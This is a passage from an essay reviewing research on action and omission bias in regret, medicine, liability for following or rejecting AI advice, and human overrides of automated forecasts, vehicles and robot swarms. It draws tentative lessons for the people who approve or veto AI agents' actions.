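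If omission bias at work is also stronger when people assign blame than when they make decisions, a manager reviewing a harmful approval may show more of it than the supervisor who gave the approval. Supervisors who expect this have a reason to refuse even if they don't have the bias themselves.

Critics had argued that omission bias might appear only when people see the harmful act and the harmful omission side by side. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman tested this by repeating an experiment of Spranca and colleagues with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one version of a story. A tennis player, John, knows that his opponent Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper. John either recommends a salad dressing that contains the pepper or says nothing while Ivan orders that dressing. Across this story and one about a dishonest witness, readers judged harmful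 acts about 0.45 standard deviations more immoral than harmful omissions.

Yet readers expected slightly more regret after the omissions, the opposite of the action effect. This may not hold for missed warnings in general. John wants Ivan to fall ill in every version, and readers may think that someone who acts on such a wish has few regrets. Jamison and colleagues did find that readers who saw more intent expected less regret.

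Omission bias also seems to conflict with the finding that people rate actions more favorably than inactions. In the first experiment in Sunderrajan's paper with Dolores Albarracín, 465 participants imagined flipping or not flipping a switch and rated the behavior from 1 to 7. Some also learned the outcome.

| Result | Flipping the switch | Not flipping it |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 5.40 | 4.34 |
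| Saves energy | 6.40 | 5.82 |
| Wastes energy | 3.13 | 3.19 |

People preferred the action when they didn't know the result, but not when the result was bad. A later experiment with 990 Americans showed the same pattern. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay suggest in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* that this can be reconciled with omission bias if people normally favor action but the possibility of harm makes inaction the norm.

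This is plausible, but the switch experiments support only part of it. Bad results removed the preference for action but didn't create a preference for inaction. That may be because wasting a little electricity is too trivial to trigger omission bias, but the experiments didn't test more serious consequences.

### Predictions for supervisors

None of these experiments involved AI agents, so what follows is inference. We can start by adding regret to the approval threshold, in which B is the benefit of a harmless action, L is the loss from a harmful one and p is the probability of harm. Let a be the supervisor's regret after approving a harmful request, and w the regret after refusing a harmless one, both on the same scale as B and L. The supervisor will then prefer to approve when:

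p < (B + w)/(B + w + L + a)

With B at 1, L at 100 and no regret, the threshold is about 1%. If w is 2, the threshold rises to 2.9%, so the engineer would approve a deletion with a 2% chance of harm, even though this loses the company about 1 on average. If w is 0 and a is 100, the threshold falls to 0.5%, so the engineer would refuse a deletion with a 0.7% chance of harm, even though approving it would gain the company about 0.3 on average. The same person can therefore show action bias or omission bias at different times, depending on which mistake they expect to regret.

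A stalled task or a recently missed problem should raise w and favor action. Suppose the engineer decided to wait last night and the backup failed. If they wait again and it fails again, they will probably find that harder to justify than a repair that went wrong. Approving the agent's proposal is also an easy way to avoid being in the same position as the coach who kept the same team.

A recent harmful approval should push people towards caution. If the engineer approved a deletion last week that destroyed a colleague's files, refusing now seems like the right correction. This caution is sensible if last week's mistake showed that the agent misjudges which files matter. It is harder to defend if a different agent caused the loss through a fault that this one doesn't share.

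Roles should also matter. Zeelenberg and colleagues suggest that firefighters probably regret failing to act more than acting ineffectively, because acting is their job. Similarly, approving fits the role of a reviewer whose job is to keep a queue of requests moving. After a few weeks it also fits the reviewer's habits and what colleagues do, so refusing becomes the exception that has to be justified. Refusing may feel more normal to a security reviewer whose job is to catch dangerous requests.

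Under a veto arrangement, someone who recently stayed silent while an agent made a mistake may interrupt the next task too readily. By contrast, supervisors may hesitate to withdraw a standing permission unless a recent failure justifies it, because withdrawing it means changing an earlier choice, and the action effect is clearest for such changes.

These predictions depend on what supervisors find out afterwards. Paul and George learned exactly what the other choice would have earned them, but an engineer who refuses a deletion may learn only that the backup failed, not what the deletion would have done. If this is typical, supervisors will see reasons to regret refusing more often than reasons to be glad they refused, and may gradually become more willing to approve.

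Researchers could test the effect of earlier results by giving two groups of supervisors the same request after different events. One group would first see a decision to wait end badly, and the other would see an approval end badly. Since both events would be unrelated to the new request, a difference in approval rates would suggest that the earlier result, rather than better information, influenced the supervisors.

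## When doctors and patients choose treatment over waiting

In surveys, hospital records and mock trials, researchers have found that doctors and patients can be biased toward either action or inaction. Many people who imagine having cancer choose surgery even when it lowers their chance of survival, while lung specialists sometimes leave a patient's care unchanged when they should change it.

### Imagining a cancer diagnosis

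*Cure me even if it kills me* (2005) asked 112 prospective jurors at a Philadelphia courthouse and 218 visitors to a Detroit airport to imagine that they had cancer. The treatment offered was either medication or surgery, and it either raised or lowered the chance of survival. The table shows how many people accepted it.

| Treatment | Raises survival | Lowers survival |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 73% | 38% |
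| Surgery | 90% | 65% |

Almost two-thirds of people chose surgery that would make them more likely to die. If everyone had chosen by survival alone, all would have accepted a helpful treatment and none a harmful one, so the two rates would add up to 100%. They added up to 111% for medication and 155% for surgery. People therefore leaned only slightly towards treatment in general but strongly towards surgery, perhaps because they pictured a surgeon taking the cancer out.

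In *Context Matters*, Lacey, Lacey and colleagues (2023) gave 1,055 people a choice between surgery and watchful waiting, which normally means monitoring a disease and treating it only if it gets worse. When surgery had the lower death rate, 71% of people chose it. When waiting had the lower death rate, 58% still chose surgery, only 13 percentage points fewer.

Lacey and colleagues measured emotional sensitivity to probabilities, meaning how closely someone's feelings follow the size of a risk. People who scored higher were more likely to choose surgery when the odds favored it, but this relationship changed when the odds favored waiting.

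These choices were hypothetical, and people may have had reasons that the death rates leave out. Someone who would worry for years about an untreated tumor might accept a higher risk to be rid of it. *Cure me even if it kills me* similarly concludes that the best option for many patients may depend partly on whether they reach an outcome actively or passively. If so, choosing surgery isn't always a bias, because the patient's relief is one of the expected results. This defense is weaker for a supervisor who approves an agent's repair to feel better, because the company bears the loss.

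### Diagnosis and the chance to operate later

People usually show omission bias, but they seem to prefer active treatment for cancer. In *What Makes a Tumor Diagnosis a Call to Action?*, Gavaruzzi, Lotto and colleagues (2011) studied whether this preference depends on what people associate with waiting, and which kinds of diagnosis make them want to act.

An online survey from 2008 with the same aims asked 282 students to choose between surgery and watchful waiting, each with a 5% chance of life-threatening consequences. Each student read one of five versions, with about 56 students per version. When students read that they had a malignant tumor and that choosing one option excluded the other, 67% chose surgery, compared with 49% when the description left open whether surgery could follow waiting.

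Students therefore favored surgery only when waiting would rule it out later. However, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because chance alone would produce an 18-point difference between groups this small about 5% or 6% of the time.

It is also unclear which choice was better. If waiting leads to life-threatening trouble for 5% of patients, and later surgery could save half of them, the risk of waiting is 2.5%, compared with 5% for surgery now. In that case, half the students chose the worse option even when they could have operated later. But if the 5% already allowed for later surgery, the two options were equally risky.

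The other three versions described a benign tumor that could become malignant, a benign tumor that could grow dangerously, and a condition with no tumor. The risks were the same, but most students given these versions preferred to wait (roughly 70% or more in each group, inferred from the reported statistics).

The word "cancer" may partly explain why patients choose treatment over waiting. According to the magazine Cancer World, researchers at the University of Toronto asked 1,314 US residents about a small, low-risk growth in the thyroid. They varied the label (cancer, tumor or nodule), the treatment (surveillance or removal of half the thyroid) and the risk of progression or recurrence (0%, 1%, 2% or 5%). The label strongly influenced people's preferences. Chin-Yee (2026), in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, calls part of the force of a cancer diagnosis the "fighter effect" and argues for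 changing it to reduce overtreatment.

### Doctors who prefer to do something

Doctors have more training in weighing risks than most patients, but they too can lean towards action. For *Do physicians have a bias toward action?* (1991), researchers wrote case descriptions and asked pediatricians whether they would insert ear tubes, order an X-ray or send the child to an emergency room. They then gave other doctors the cases in which the first group was least likely to act. The new doctors were more inclined to insert ear tubes (p = 0.004, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 0.4% of the time). The shift towards ordering X-rays was weaker (p = 0.076).

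One possible explanation is regression to the mean. If the first reviewers' ratings were low partly by luck, a second set of ratings would tend to be higher. Another possible explanation is that doctors compare the cases in front of them, so the worst case in a mild group looks serious. Both explanations also predict that doctors who saw only the cases most likely to need action would choose action less often, but they did not. This makes a bias towards acting more plausible. However, the researchers compared doctors with each other rather than with a correct answer, so the first reviewers may have been too cautious.

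For *Unexplained complaints in primary care* (2013), Kiderman, Ilan and colleagues sent descriptions of five real patients to 130 primary care doctors in Israel, and 100 replied. The patients had unusual symptoms, no clear diagnosis and no apparent need for urgent care. One was a healthy man of 23 who had lost some feeling in a small patch of skin behind his knee. On average, 87% of doctors chose some kind of action, such as a test, a specialist's opinion or a prescription, and 13% chose only to see the patient again. Together, the doctors suggested an average of 22 different diagnoses for each patient, and they were more confident about what to do (5.6 out of 10) than about what was wrong (4.3).

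The 87% is not clear evidence of bias, because the doctors couldn't have known that all five patients' symptoms would eventually go away without specific treatment, and many of the actions they chose were ways of finding out more. On average, 48% would have consulted a specialist, 45% would have ordered tests and 29% would have tried a treatment (doctors could choose more than one). The share who chose only follow-up ranged from 34% for the man with the numb patch to 2% for a woman of 69 who had felt sick for a month. Kiderman and colleagues found that doctors prefer to act when they are unsure, but did not establish how often acting was worse than waiting.

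### Specialists who leave things alone

*Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine* (2005) reports a survey sent to 500 randomly chosen American lung specialists, 125 of whom replied. Each specialist received one of two versions of the same cases. One version included the option to do nothing and leave the patient's current care in place.

Offering doctors the option to leave things as they were led to worse decisions in two of the three cases. When doctors evaluated a possible blood clot in the lung, 71% chose a suboptimal strategy with the option, compared with 53% without it. For septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the figures were 50% and 29%. In a case about tube feeding, the option made no clear difference.

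This experiment is better evidence of bias than the Israeli survey, because the researchers assigned the versions at random and identified which choices were suboptimal. But only a quarter of the doctors replied. Running three comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. After a standard correction for this, the result for septic shock (p = 0.016) would still be statistically significant, but only just, and the result for blood clots (p = 0.048) would not. The experiment also can't separate omission bias from a preference for the status quo, because the same option let doctors both avoid acting and keep things as they were.

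The lung specialists and the primary care doctors may differ because "normal" means different things in their work. A patient who visits a primary care doctor with a strange symptom expects a response. A patient in intensive care is already receiving treatment, so leaving things alone means continuing it. If things go badly, norm theory therefore predicts more regret after waiting in primary care, but more after changing the treatment in intensive care.

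In *Countering cognitive biases in minimising low value care*, Scott, Soon and colleagues (2017) instead say that doctors feel more regret after withholding a treatment that might have helped than after giving one that didn't, especially when a mistake could be fatal. Emergency doctors, for example, knowingly order too many scans for fear of missing an unlikely but deadly condition. This fits the primary care doctors, but it doesn't explain why the lung specialists held back when treating septic shock. None of these experiments gave the same cases to doctors from different specialties, so the difference between the two groups could also come from the cases or the methods.

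### Surgery and childbirth

Hospital records show what doctors do with real patients, but it is harder to tell from them whether a decision was wrong. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings* (Aylmore, Agarwal et al., 2025) reviewed 21 studies of surgeons, three of which linked commission bias to harm. In 655 general surgery cases with complications, commission bias was associated with a more than 20% higher incidence of severe harm relative to minor harm. In another analysis of general surgery, it was associated with more errors in managing patients. The third study found commission bias in a bowel operation after which the join between the two ends failed.

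The same three studies also identified omission bias, which was also associated with management errors, though not with severe harm in the 655 cases. The review therefore doesn't show that surgeons operate too often overall. Someone who knows that an operation ended badly may too readily call it unnecessary, and a sample of complications leaves out needless operations that went well. Aylmore and colleagues describe the evidence as low quality.

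Childbirth is easier to study, because there are only two ways to deliver a baby and doctors make the choice often. Manasvini Singh, a health economist at UMass Amherst, analyzed 86,345 deliveries by 231 doctors at two hospitals over 21 years. After a cesarean with complications, doctors were 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points more likely to switch to a vaginal delivery for their next patient. After a vaginal delivery with complications, they were 0.1 to 1.1 points more likely to switch to a cesarean. (The ranges come from different statistical models.)

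*Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room* (Li and Colby, 2021), a commentary on Singh's study, reports that the result held across 2,560 versions of the analysis. Only the doctor's most recent delivery mattered. The effect was slightly larger when the two deliveries were less than 20 hours apart and disappeared when they were more than 72 hours apart. More experienced doctors switched more often. Switching was associated with slightly worse patient outcomes, including a higher risk of death for the mother or baby.

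Doctors switched away from surgery as well as towards it, so this isn't a general preference for acting. It resembles the experiments on soccer coaches, in which an earlier loss made keeping the same team seem more regrettable. But a coach can learn something about a team from a loss, whereas doctors usually learn little about the next patient from a complication in the last one.

Aylmore and colleagues describe a study of 282 colorectal surgeons in which 36% began testing the bowel for leaks more often after patients they hadn't tested developed leaks. Their review classifies this as recency bias, or giving too much weight to recent events. But if those surgeons had been testing too little, the leaks were a good reason to test more.

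### Bleeding and strokes

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, lowers that risk but can cause serious bleeding. Researchers in Ontario examined how doctors treating the condition reacted to two kinds of bad result: bleeding in a patient taking warfarin, which the drug may have caused, and a stroke in a patient not taking it, which the drug might have prevented.

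The researchers compared the 90 days before and after each event. Among 530 doctors with a patient who bled while taking warfarin, the odds of prescribing it to other patients fell by 21% (95% confidence interval 0% to 38%). A doctor who had been prescribing it to half of such patients would now prescribe it to about 44%. When a patient who wasn't taking warfarin had a stroke, the doctor's prescribing did not change significantly. Neither event significantly changed how often doctors prescribed a different heart drug, so the drop after bleeding was probably specific to warfarin.

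Doctors can easily blame a bleed on the drug, while a stroke looks like part of the disease. This is a simpler explanation for the pattern than omission bias, though omission bias would also produce it. The result is also borderline, and prescribing may have changed slightly after strokes even though the study found no significant change. Unlike the switching in Singh's study, the fall in prescribing was larger among patients the doctor treated later after the event.

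### When doctors can't be sued

Some doctors treat more because they fear lawsuits, a practice known as defensive medicine. *Behavioural factors associated with fear of litigation* (Elaraby, Altieri and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 56 studies of how this fear affects the use of cesareans. In a survey of 403 obstetricians in Brazil, 67.5% thought vaginal birth carried a greater risk of a lawsuit if there were complications, while only 0.5% thought a cesarean did.

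Six of the 56 studies described doctors who performed cesareans to "do something" rather than wait for an uncertain labor to progress. Elaraby and colleagues classify this as commission bias, but also cite evidence that unnecessary cesareans don't reduce the risk of a lawsuit. In one American study, clinicians who had been sued were more likely to recommend a cesarean than those who hadn't (17.2% against 11.3%). This doesn't show that the lawsuits changed how they practiced, because clinicians who are sued may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

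The US military health system allows a better test. Active-duty patients cannot sue over care at military hospitals but can sue over care at civilian ones, while their family members can sue over both. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared these groups and also used the closure of some military hospitals, which moved patients to civilian care. It estimates that protecting doctors from lawsuits reduces inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), adds that patients who couldn't sue received 22% less diagnostic testing.

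Frakes and Gruber (2020), in *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, found the opposite in childbirth, where protection from lawsuits leads to more cesareans, again with no measurable harm. According to MIT News, in *Moving beyond "defensive medicine"*, the data covered 1,016,606 births and the increase was about 4%. If doctors would otherwise perform 25 cesareans per 100 births, this would mean one more.

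Fear of lawsuits therefore seems to encourage tests and slightly discourage cesareans, at least in this system. Jonathan Gruber told MIT News that doctors who worry about errors of commission may treat patients less. A cesarean that goes wrong can be such an error. A test rarely does obvious harm, so ordering one may protect a doctor at little risk. The cesarean finding contrasts with what the Brazilian obstetricians believe, although they work under different laws. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive" in both papers, and active-duty patients are healthier than most.

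A doctor who orders a useless scan to avoid a lawsuit is not necessarily biased, because the scan may be in the doctor's interest but not the patient's. Scott and colleagues suggest that doctors ask themselves, "am I treating myself or the patient?" A supervisor who approves a risky action to avoid a manager's criticism has the same conflict of interest.

### Blame for disagreeing with AI

When a doctor uses an AI system, people can also blame the doctor for following its advice or for rejecting it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* with a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults. Each person read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave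 the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with members of the public in the United States and Germany and with German doctors. The table shows average ratings from both papers.

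| Who rated the decision | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | High dose, as AI advised | High dose, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, Americans rated both the standard dose and the high dose 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended that dose. They rated the standard dose 0.68 points higher than the high one, whether or not the AI agreed. Agreeing with the AI therefore raised ratings almost twice as much as following standard care.

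The advantage of agreeing with the AI had fallen to 0.42 points among Americans by 2023. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the two surveys also worded the question differently. In all three later groups, people judged a doctor who rejected standard advice more harshly than one who accepted it. When the AI recommended the high dose, people rated doctors similarly whether they accepted or rejected the advice. A doctor who doubts unusual advice from an AI may therefore gain little legal protection by sticking to standard care.

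The doctors in these stories chose between two doses, so the results concern blame for disagreeing with a machine rather than for acting. Another experiment tested blame for failing to act. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). A radiologist had missed bleeding in one patient's brain and an abnormality in another patient's chest. The table shows the share of jurors who sided with the patient, as reported in 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

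| What jurors read about AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too, with its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Jurors were harsher on the radiologist who missed a problem when the AI had found it. If the AI had missed it too, that did not clearly protect the radiologist. In the brain case, the AI's miss helped the radiologist more when jurors also knew how often the system wrongly reported that a scan was normal. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right, and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

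Penn State's March 2026 follow-up, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed after the AI had flagged the scan. Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Jurors may have valued the independent judgement or the extra effort of a second look.

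Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then go through follow-up tests and anxiety. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test whether jurors would also blame a radiologist who followed a false alarm and ordered a biopsy that injured a healthy patient. If jurors would blame that radiologist just as much, the incentive to agree with AI would be weaker.

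*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that a doctor may face liability for following a wrong AI recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. It cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor.

### Pay, patients' wishes and mistaken beliefs

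Doctors may also treat too much because treatment pays better, which wouldn't be action bias. According to MIT News, doctors effectively earn more for a cesarean than for a vaginal birth. This probably doesn't explain the extra cesareans at military hospitals, because doctors in the military system are more likely to receive a salary, but it could contribute to high rates elsewhere.

Other doctors do what patients and families want. Pressure from patients and families appeared in 19 of the 56 studies that Elaraby and colleagues reviewed, while commission bias appeared in six. Asking doctors what they would choose for themselves is one way to reduce the influence of this pressure. *Physicians' views and knowledge on the antibiotic treatment of pneumonia* describes an Israeli survey about feeding tubes for people with advanced dementia. Many of the doctors believed that the tubes prevent pneumonia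 and pressure sores, but over two-thirds wouldn't want one themselves. In another study, doctors chose palliative care, which aims at comfort, more often for themselves than for their patients.

The paper suggests that doctors choosing their own care feel no pressure from families, workplaces or social norms. This fits Patt and Zeckhauser's finding that people lean more towards action when deciding for others. However, a doctor's own wishes aren't the right standard for everyone, and treating a patient who wants treatment may respect that patient's values.

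Mistaken beliefs can also cause overtreatment. Scott and colleagues point out that patients who do badly may never return, so the doctor mostly sees satisfied ones. Some patients would also have improved without treatment. A doctor who learns from such experience may overestimate how well a treatment works. Like the goalkeepers who underestimated how many penalties go to the center, this doctor may mainly need better information.

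The experiments with stated risks avoid many of these problems. The people who chose harmful surgery in an imaginary scenario had no income at stake, no fear of a lawsuit and no need to guess the death rates. The lung specialists also had no real patient or family to satisfy. These experiments give some of the clearest signs of bias in medicine, even though the first group leaned towards acting and the second towards not acting.

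### What might apply to supervisors of AI agents

None of these studies tested people who approve AI agents' actions, so we can only infer which findings would apply to them. The finding about reversible waiting seems the most relevant, although the evidence for it is thin. An engineer who refuses to let an agent delete backup snapshots tonight can usually approve the deletion tomorrow. If supervisors behave like the students in the 2008 survey, they should be less eager to approve an action when they realize refusing only postpones it.

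Alarming labels might work like a cancer diagnosis. An engineer may be quicker to approve a repair for a "critical storage failure" than for a disk that is 98% full, even if both describe the same fault. To test this, researchers would have to make clear that the risks are identical, because a label like "critical" normally carries information about the danger.

Supervisors may also react too strongly to the last result. They often make decisions minutes apart, well within the 20 hours in which doctors were most likely to switch delivery methods. The warfarin study suggests that a harmful approval may affect supervisors more than a harmful refusal. The Ontario doctors whose patients had strokes without warfarin did not measurably change what they prescribed. A stronger reaction to harmful approvals would counter the gradual drift towards approval that we might expect if failures after refusals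 are easier to see.

The experiments on blame could apply where a manager reviews decisions after an accident. A supervisor who rejects an agent's correct advice may look more careless than one who made the same mistake without an agent, and may start approving requests to avoid blame. A manager who knows how often the agent is wrong might be more forgiving, as the mock jurors were. The findings may not fully apply, though, because managers usually know more about the work than jurors know about medicine, and most agent mistakes are less serious than a missed brain bleed.

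Other findings depend more on features specific to medicine. Few people fear a full disk the way they fear cancer, and a supervisor usually doesn't earn a fee for approving an action or have to reassure a frightened family. The preference for surgery over pills may come from how people think about their bodies.

Many of the 87% of Israeli doctors who chose to act wanted tests or a second opinion. For the engineer, that would be like opening the snapshots or asking a colleague before deciding whether to delete anything. So the 87% figure also isn't a reason to expect supervisors to approve most requests.

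## When people override automated systems that should have been left alone

An urge to act can also lead a supervisor to interfere with work that is going well, especially under a veto arrangement. Long before AI agents existed, researchers studied how people correct sales forecasts, redirect unmanned vehicles and steer swarms of simple robots. Those systems were much less capable than today's agents, so we can't use them to estimate how often an agent needs correcting, but people's readiness to step in has probably changed less than the systems have.

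### Small changes to sales forecasts

Many companies use software to forecast demand and let staff adjust the results. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Staff had adjusted 75% of the forecasts. The food company's staff adjusted 91% of theirs. The retailer's staff adjusted only about 8%, perhaps because four people had to make over 26,000 forecasts each week.

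Outside the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points, so the staff knew something useful. (The error is the gap between the forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales.) Large adjustments tended to help, but small ones made little difference and sometimes made the forecast worse. Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones, over a third of which moved the forecast in the wrong direction. If staff had made only the downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by more than 20 percentage points. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, likewise found that small and upward adjustments did worst.

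Action bias doesn't explain why upward adjustments did worse, because raising a forecast and lowering it are both actions. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. The small adjustments look more like action bias, because forecasters sometimes seemed to make them to show that they were still doing their job. Senior managers may notice if a large change goes wrong, so people mostly make one when they have good information. But a small change can also be a sensible response to weak information. A forecaster who hears a rumor that a competitor will cut prices might reasonably lower a forecast by 2% rather than 20%.

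Even harmless tweaks take time. The drug company held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people at such meetings adjust more of the early forecasts and accept the later ones unchanged, once they are tired and feel they have done enough to justify the meeting. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a tired supervisor with a veto might make fewer needless interventions and also miss more harmful actions.

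The retailer's upward adjustments looked very harmful at first, because they raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But the forecasters had never clearly defined what they were forecasting, and they were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the highest demand, rather than the most likely sales. An engineer who edits an agent's plan may likewise be protecting something that nobody told the agent about, and the edit will look needless to anyone who judges it by the agent's stated goal.

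### Merchants who overrule the software

More accurate forecasts don't always lead to higher profits. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered profits on mature and declining products.

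A later experiment at a spare parts chain had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that letting merchants change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm raised profitability by 4.92%, compared with leaving everything to the software. The results may differ because merchants in the later experiment changed only an input, and the algorithm still set the stock levels. Neither experiment compared the two kinds of override directly.

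The later experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The table, based on the web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, shows the forecasts' average squared error, scaled for the number of stores. Lower numbers mean more accurate forecasts.

| Products | Software alone | With merchants' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Growing | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| Higher-margin half | 2.55 | 1.81 |
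| Lower-margin half | 2.18 | 2.69 |

The merchants made the forecasts for growing products far more accurate, probably because the software had little sales history to work with. But only 521 of the products were growing. For established products, the merchants barely changed average accuracy. The increase in error for the lower-margin half could be due to chance.

All of the net gain in profit came from the 30% of products with the highest gross margins. The merchants' changes reduced profits on products in the third and fourth tenths from the bottom. Yet merchants changed the forecasts for 79% of established products in the lower-margin half, close to the 82% in the higher-margin half. We would expect a bigger difference if they had stepped in only where they could raise profits. Of the experiment's results, this one looks most like action bias, although the merchants may not have known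 which of their changes would help.

Kesavan and colleagues also tested whether the merchants knew anything that the software didn't. Let e be the error in the software's forecast and m the merchant's change to it. The variance of the final error, which measures how widely the errors are spread, is:

var(e + m) = var(e) + var(m) + 2cov(e, m)

The last term, the covariance, is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise forecasts that are too low. Random changes have a covariance of zero, so they only add noise equal to var(m). In the experiment, var(m) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065. The merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance, but their knowledge removed about 4,130 (twice the covariance), for a net reduction of roughly 1,770.

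We can use the same figures to check whether the merchants overreacted. If we multiply every change by a number k, the effect on the variance is k²var(m) + 2k·cov(e, m), which is lowest when k is 2,065/2,361, or about 0.87. The ideal changes would therefore have been 13% smaller, but they would have made the reduction in variance only about 2% larger. On average, then, the merchants overreacted only slightly, though this average could hide needless changes to forecasts for products that sell in small numbers.

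### Replanning for unmanned vehicles

Operators of unmanned vehicles have less time to think. In a simulation developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one person supervises several vehicles that search for targets, track them and destroy hostile ones. An automated planner assigns the vehicles' tasks, and the operator approves the overall plan. If the operator does nothing, the vehicles carry on with the last approved plan.

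In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010), an automated planner prompted operators to look at a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Operators could also request a new plan at any time, then accept, reject or try to modify it. The researchers call this replanning, whether or not the operator adopts the new plan. Rapid replanning increased operators' workload and made the system perform worse. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own did particularly badly.

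In *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, a master's thesis that builds on this experiment, Clare (2010) adds that operators who worked well with the planner performed better and had lower workload. But nobody assigned operators at random to cooperate or not, so people who were struggling for other reasons may also have replanned more. Distrust could also have contributed. Poor performance was associated with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft, and about 35% of participants found the planner frustrating. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do".

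*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) describes a follow-up experiment in which 29 operators were given a dial to set the time between prompts. Each operator ran three 15-minute missions, which began with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. When the interval started at 120 seconds, 21 of the 29 changed it, and the median final setting was 68.5 seconds. Clare and colleagues say that operators "could not wait the full 120 seconds", possibly because they were bored.

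This sounds like action bias, but many operators seem to have wanted a moderate amount to do rather than as much as possible. In the missions that began with a prompt every 30 seconds, the average setting had risen to about 71 seconds by the end. Opening a new plan is also a way of checking, which is a mistake only if it takes attention away from something more valuable.

It's also unclear how much harm the replanning did. Operators found the fewest targets in the missions that began with the fastest prompts. But they replanned about equally often on average whichever interval they started with, so the prompts themselves may have distracted them. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010) reports that when operators replanned more, the vehicles destroyed more targets but tracked them less well. Whether an operator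 replanned too often therefore depends on how important destroying targets is compared with tracking them.

Trusting an automated planner less can improve results, so an operator who sometimes overrides it can do better than one who never questions it. Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015), in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that people who often played video games tended to trust the automation too much. Before the missions, the researchers primed some of these gamers to trust it less and others to trust it more. The system performed 10% better with the gamers primed to trust it less.

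### When waiting helps a robot swarm

A robot swarm is a group of simple robots that coordinate by reacting to their neighbors, without a leader. Most robots perform worse the longer a person ignores them, but a swarm can perform better if the person leaves it alone for a while after a command, so that the robots can settle. Researchers call this neglect benevolence.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated robots around a field containing 40 targets. When an operator sent a new direction, each robot interpreted it slightly wrongly, then corrected itself by averaging its direction with its neighbors'. Every new command brought the errors back. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so it helped to keep the swarm together.

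Each operator completed the task under three conditions. In the first, commands took effect immediately. In the second, signals were delayed by 10 seconds in each direction, so operators waited 20 seconds to see what a command had done. In the third, the delay remained, but the screen also showed the robots' predicted positions. The table shows the averages.

| Condition | Commands sent | Connectedness of the swarm | Targets found |
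|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

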